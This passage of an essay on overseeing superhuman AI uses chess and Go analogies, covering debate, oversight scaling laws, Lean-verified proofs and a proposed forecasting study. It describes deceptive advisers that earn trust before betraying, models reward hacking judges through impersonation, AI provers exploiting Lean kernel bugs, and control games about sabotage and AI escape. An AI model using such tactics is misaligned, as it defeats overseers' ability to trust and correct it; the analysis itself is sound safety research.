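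The result is encouraging, but the liars were not very effective. They gave mostly good advice at first to win Alex's trust, and the engine's position collapsed before one of them had betrayed him. That liar did invent a danger to Alex's queen at move 21, to steer him away from a move that the honest adviser supported. Later analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, and everyone distrusted the idea because it looked like a trick.

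In the second game, by contrast, the advised player lost. He was a beginner, and the gap in skill was wider. The loss followed a blunder that one of the liars had recommended and the honest adviser had opposed. Afterwards he correctly identified both liars, once the organiser had reminded him that there were two. He was short of time and had trouble with chess notation, which makes the game harder to interpret. Still, the two games suggest that knowing whom to trust matters less than being able to judge the moves, and that judging them becomes too hard as the gap grows.

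The organiser never held a third game. A follow-up, *AI debate*, invited readers to judge written arguments about single positions, which would produce more decisions per hour than whole games. Language models could also take all the roles, as they do in *Under the Influence* (2026). That paper measures how persuasive a model is as an adviser separately from how vigilant it is as a player.

### Debate and the size of the gap

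In the forum games, Alex benefited from hearing the advisers disagree. Researchers in scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker supervisors judge stronger AI systems, use this kind of disagreement in a method called debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.

Some early successes of debate give little evidence about how it would work in chess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that in many experiments the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, so they could help just by quoting it. The advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the passage too, and was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. A chess player already sees the whole board but lacks the skill to judge it, and debaters cannot supply that skill just by pointing out what is on the board.

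An opponent can still make it harder to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued unopposed learned tricks such as impersonation and claiming that the judge was convinced. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy with a weakened judge almost to the level a normal judge achieved without one. Most such experiments use AI models as judges, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that difference in its title.

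Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how far oversight can stretch as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the chess formula:

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

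They then related these ratings to the models' general ability and calculated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
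| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score 9.1%, and in two of the games the overseer does hardly better. Debate looks much safer, but a judge tossing a coin would get a single debate right half the time. The overseer figures come from lines fitted to games between language models, with no people involved, so they are a rough guide at best.

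The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability and neither role has a built-in advantage, overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together, so dividing the gap lowers the chance of success. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, the chance of success is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four.

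The weaker side therefore needs a head start in oversight, as it does in the handicap matches. Go organisers can provide one by putting two extra stones on the board, but in oversight it has to come from the design of the task. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks that favour the overseer from the outset and in which added capability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

In an older experiment, Burns and colleagues (2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) trained strong language models on weaker models' answers to chess puzzles. The strong models outperformed their supervisors only slightly when the difference in size was large, and by more when it was small.

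### Proofs that nobody foresaw

The best evidence that people can check work far beyond their own ability now comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours.

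OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so they did not even need to predict which way the answer would go. They turned most of their effort to the problem only after nearly 100 agents surprised them by settling a related question about fluids without viscosity.

A different model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verify it. Lean accepts a theorem only if a small program called the kernel can confirm each step. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), this suits AI because the checker is small and separate from the search for a proof, so the search can be as complicated and unreliable as anyone likes. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

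This kind of checking used to take far too much work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. That assumes a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, so the estimate could be far off, but even a tenth of it would be a large saving.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people care about. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and only a person can judge the second. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, therefore wants a file for each famous problem that states the target before anyone claims a proof. Such a file can be hard to write, and *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists its statements of the Hodge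 conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets.

The checker must also withstand a powerful search for its weaknesses. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI systems trained by reinforcement "will exploit every shortcut". A participant in Rute's discussion recalls that in 2025 some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 turned out to rely on a bug in Lean. A routine check of the proofs' assumptions would have exposed them. The Lean manual now treats any unreviewed AI proof as possibly malicious. For high-stakes cases it recommends Comparator, a tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted person wrote.

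Even that tool failed to protect against a bug that came to light in July 2026. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of a kernel error. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that a separate checker lacked this bug but had another, and that one proof could have exploited both.

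The KataGo adversary also searched a fixed program for its mistakes, but the weakness it found was much harder to repair. Lean's developers located a faulty rule in a small program and corrected it before OpenAI announced its proof. KataGo's weakness was spread through a trained network and survived well over a year of retraining. A supervisor who relies on a checker is in a much better position if the checker is simple enough for people to repair.

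People can also accept a verified proof without understanding it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, observes that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation. One reader reports that formal proofs of some results in that field are about 1,000 times as long as the human versions. A mathematician can thus be sure that a theorem is true without being any better at predicting what the system will prove next, just as a Go professional can play an engine's opening correctly without understanding it.

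Board games have something like a proof in a few places. A tablebase settles every chess position with few enough pieces, and anyone can check a forced checkmate by playing through it. Most moves can't be justified this way, and most of what people ask AI systems to do is more like those moves. Formal checking can work outside mathematics, for instance to test whether a set of security policies is consistent. But someone must first write down exactly what counts as correct, and nobody knows how to do that for medical advice or a business plan.

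### Judging by results

Results are the easiest evidence to use, because a supervisor can count a system's successes without predicting or understanding what it does. This has worked well in games. Match results showed that engines were superhuman long before people could explain their moves, and the Leela odds games gave a usable estimate of how large a head start a player of a given strength needs.

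How much a good record proves depends on the number and kind of trials in it. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for trials like those already seen. Vulnerable rings are so rare in ordinary play that thousands of games would have shown little sign of KataGo's weakness, but an opponent who knew about it could produce such a ring almost every time.

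A deceptive system makes results still less informative. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two of many doors, and an adviser suggests which door to open each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a deceptive adviser would never give away the great prize to win trust.

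A good record is reassuring only if the system could not gain more from a later betrayal than it gave up by helping. Suppose one door hides a trap that does far more harm than the great prize is worth, but only if the player opens it second. A deceptive adviser then has reason to recommend the great prize first, so the player can't use the first result to judge whether the adviser is honest. One of the liars in the LessWrong game followed much the same plan, and Alex trusted him more than the honest adviser.

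Games also have rules that settle who won, and losing one usually does little harm. A supervisor of an AI system may have to decide whether a result was good, perhaps years before its effects are clear, and cannot run 3,000 trials of a decision that comes up once. Judging a system by its results is probably the best method available where mistakes are frequent, easy to recognise and do little harm, but it protects much less well against a rare disaster.

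### A direct test of prediction

The game record should be most informative about anticipation, but the evidence for this method is mostly indirect. A brief search found no experiment in which experts forecast a superhuman engine's moves, evaluations and errors. The closest is the study in which four grandmasters solved AlphaZero puzzles before and after seeing examples. Its first version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), found that stronger players did not gain more, but four people are too few to establish this. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that researchers who study human chess already examine confidence and reliance on advice, so most of the tools for a better experiment exist.

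Such an experiment could recruit Go professionals and show each 200 unpublished positions from after move 60, where memorised openings help least. The researchers would leave out forced moves and include some positions where the engine plays the obvious move and some where it does not. In about one in five positions, the engine's normal choice would be a serious mistake according to a much longer search and a second engine. Players would know that proportion but not which positions it covered. For each position, they would write down their own move, then answer three questions about the engine.

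| Question | Measure | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is each move? | The −log₂ p penalty for the engine's move | A weaker version of the engine |
| What win probability will it report? | Distance from the engine's figure | The weaker version's figure |
| How likely is its move to be a serious mistake? | The same penalty, for the answer "mistake" or "sound" | Saying 20% every time |

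Asking players for their own move would show whether they just expect the engine to play as they would. People who predicted a chatbot's choices made that assumption, expecting it to choose what they would choose themselves.

The weaker engine could be hard to beat as a baseline. Suppose it chooses the same move as the stronger one 70% of the time. In a position with 30 legal moves, a forecast that gives 70% to the weaker engine's choice and divides the rest equally would have an average penalty of 2.3 bits. An expert could do better even with a first choice that was right only half the time. If the expert gave that move 50% and split the rest equally among three alternatives, and one of those was always the stronger engine's move when the first choice was wrong, the average penalty would be 1.8 bits. If experts could not beat the weaker engine, a supervisor would do better to consult a weaker,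 trusted program than an experienced person.

The study would need far more answers than usual. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave five rated chess players 20 puzzles each and asked for the single best move. The two best players both scored 75%, but with so few puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 positions and 30 professionals in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of 4 or 5 points, if players' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

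The groups would consist of players of similar strength who had studied with engines for different lengths of time, say two, five and nine years. Years of study are hard to separate from age, so the researchers should also show a random half of each group the engine's answer after every forecast for a month, then retest everyone on new positions. If the feedback improved predictions in new positions, it would offer players a kind of training that ordinary engine study seldom provides.

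For the final test, the researchers could switch the engine to different settings, such as KataGo's handicap mode, in some positions. They would warn the players that this might happen but not tell them when. Players who had learned to predict the engine only at its original settings would become less accurate but no less confident. The most useful players for supervision would be those whose confidence fell as soon as the engine began to behave differently.
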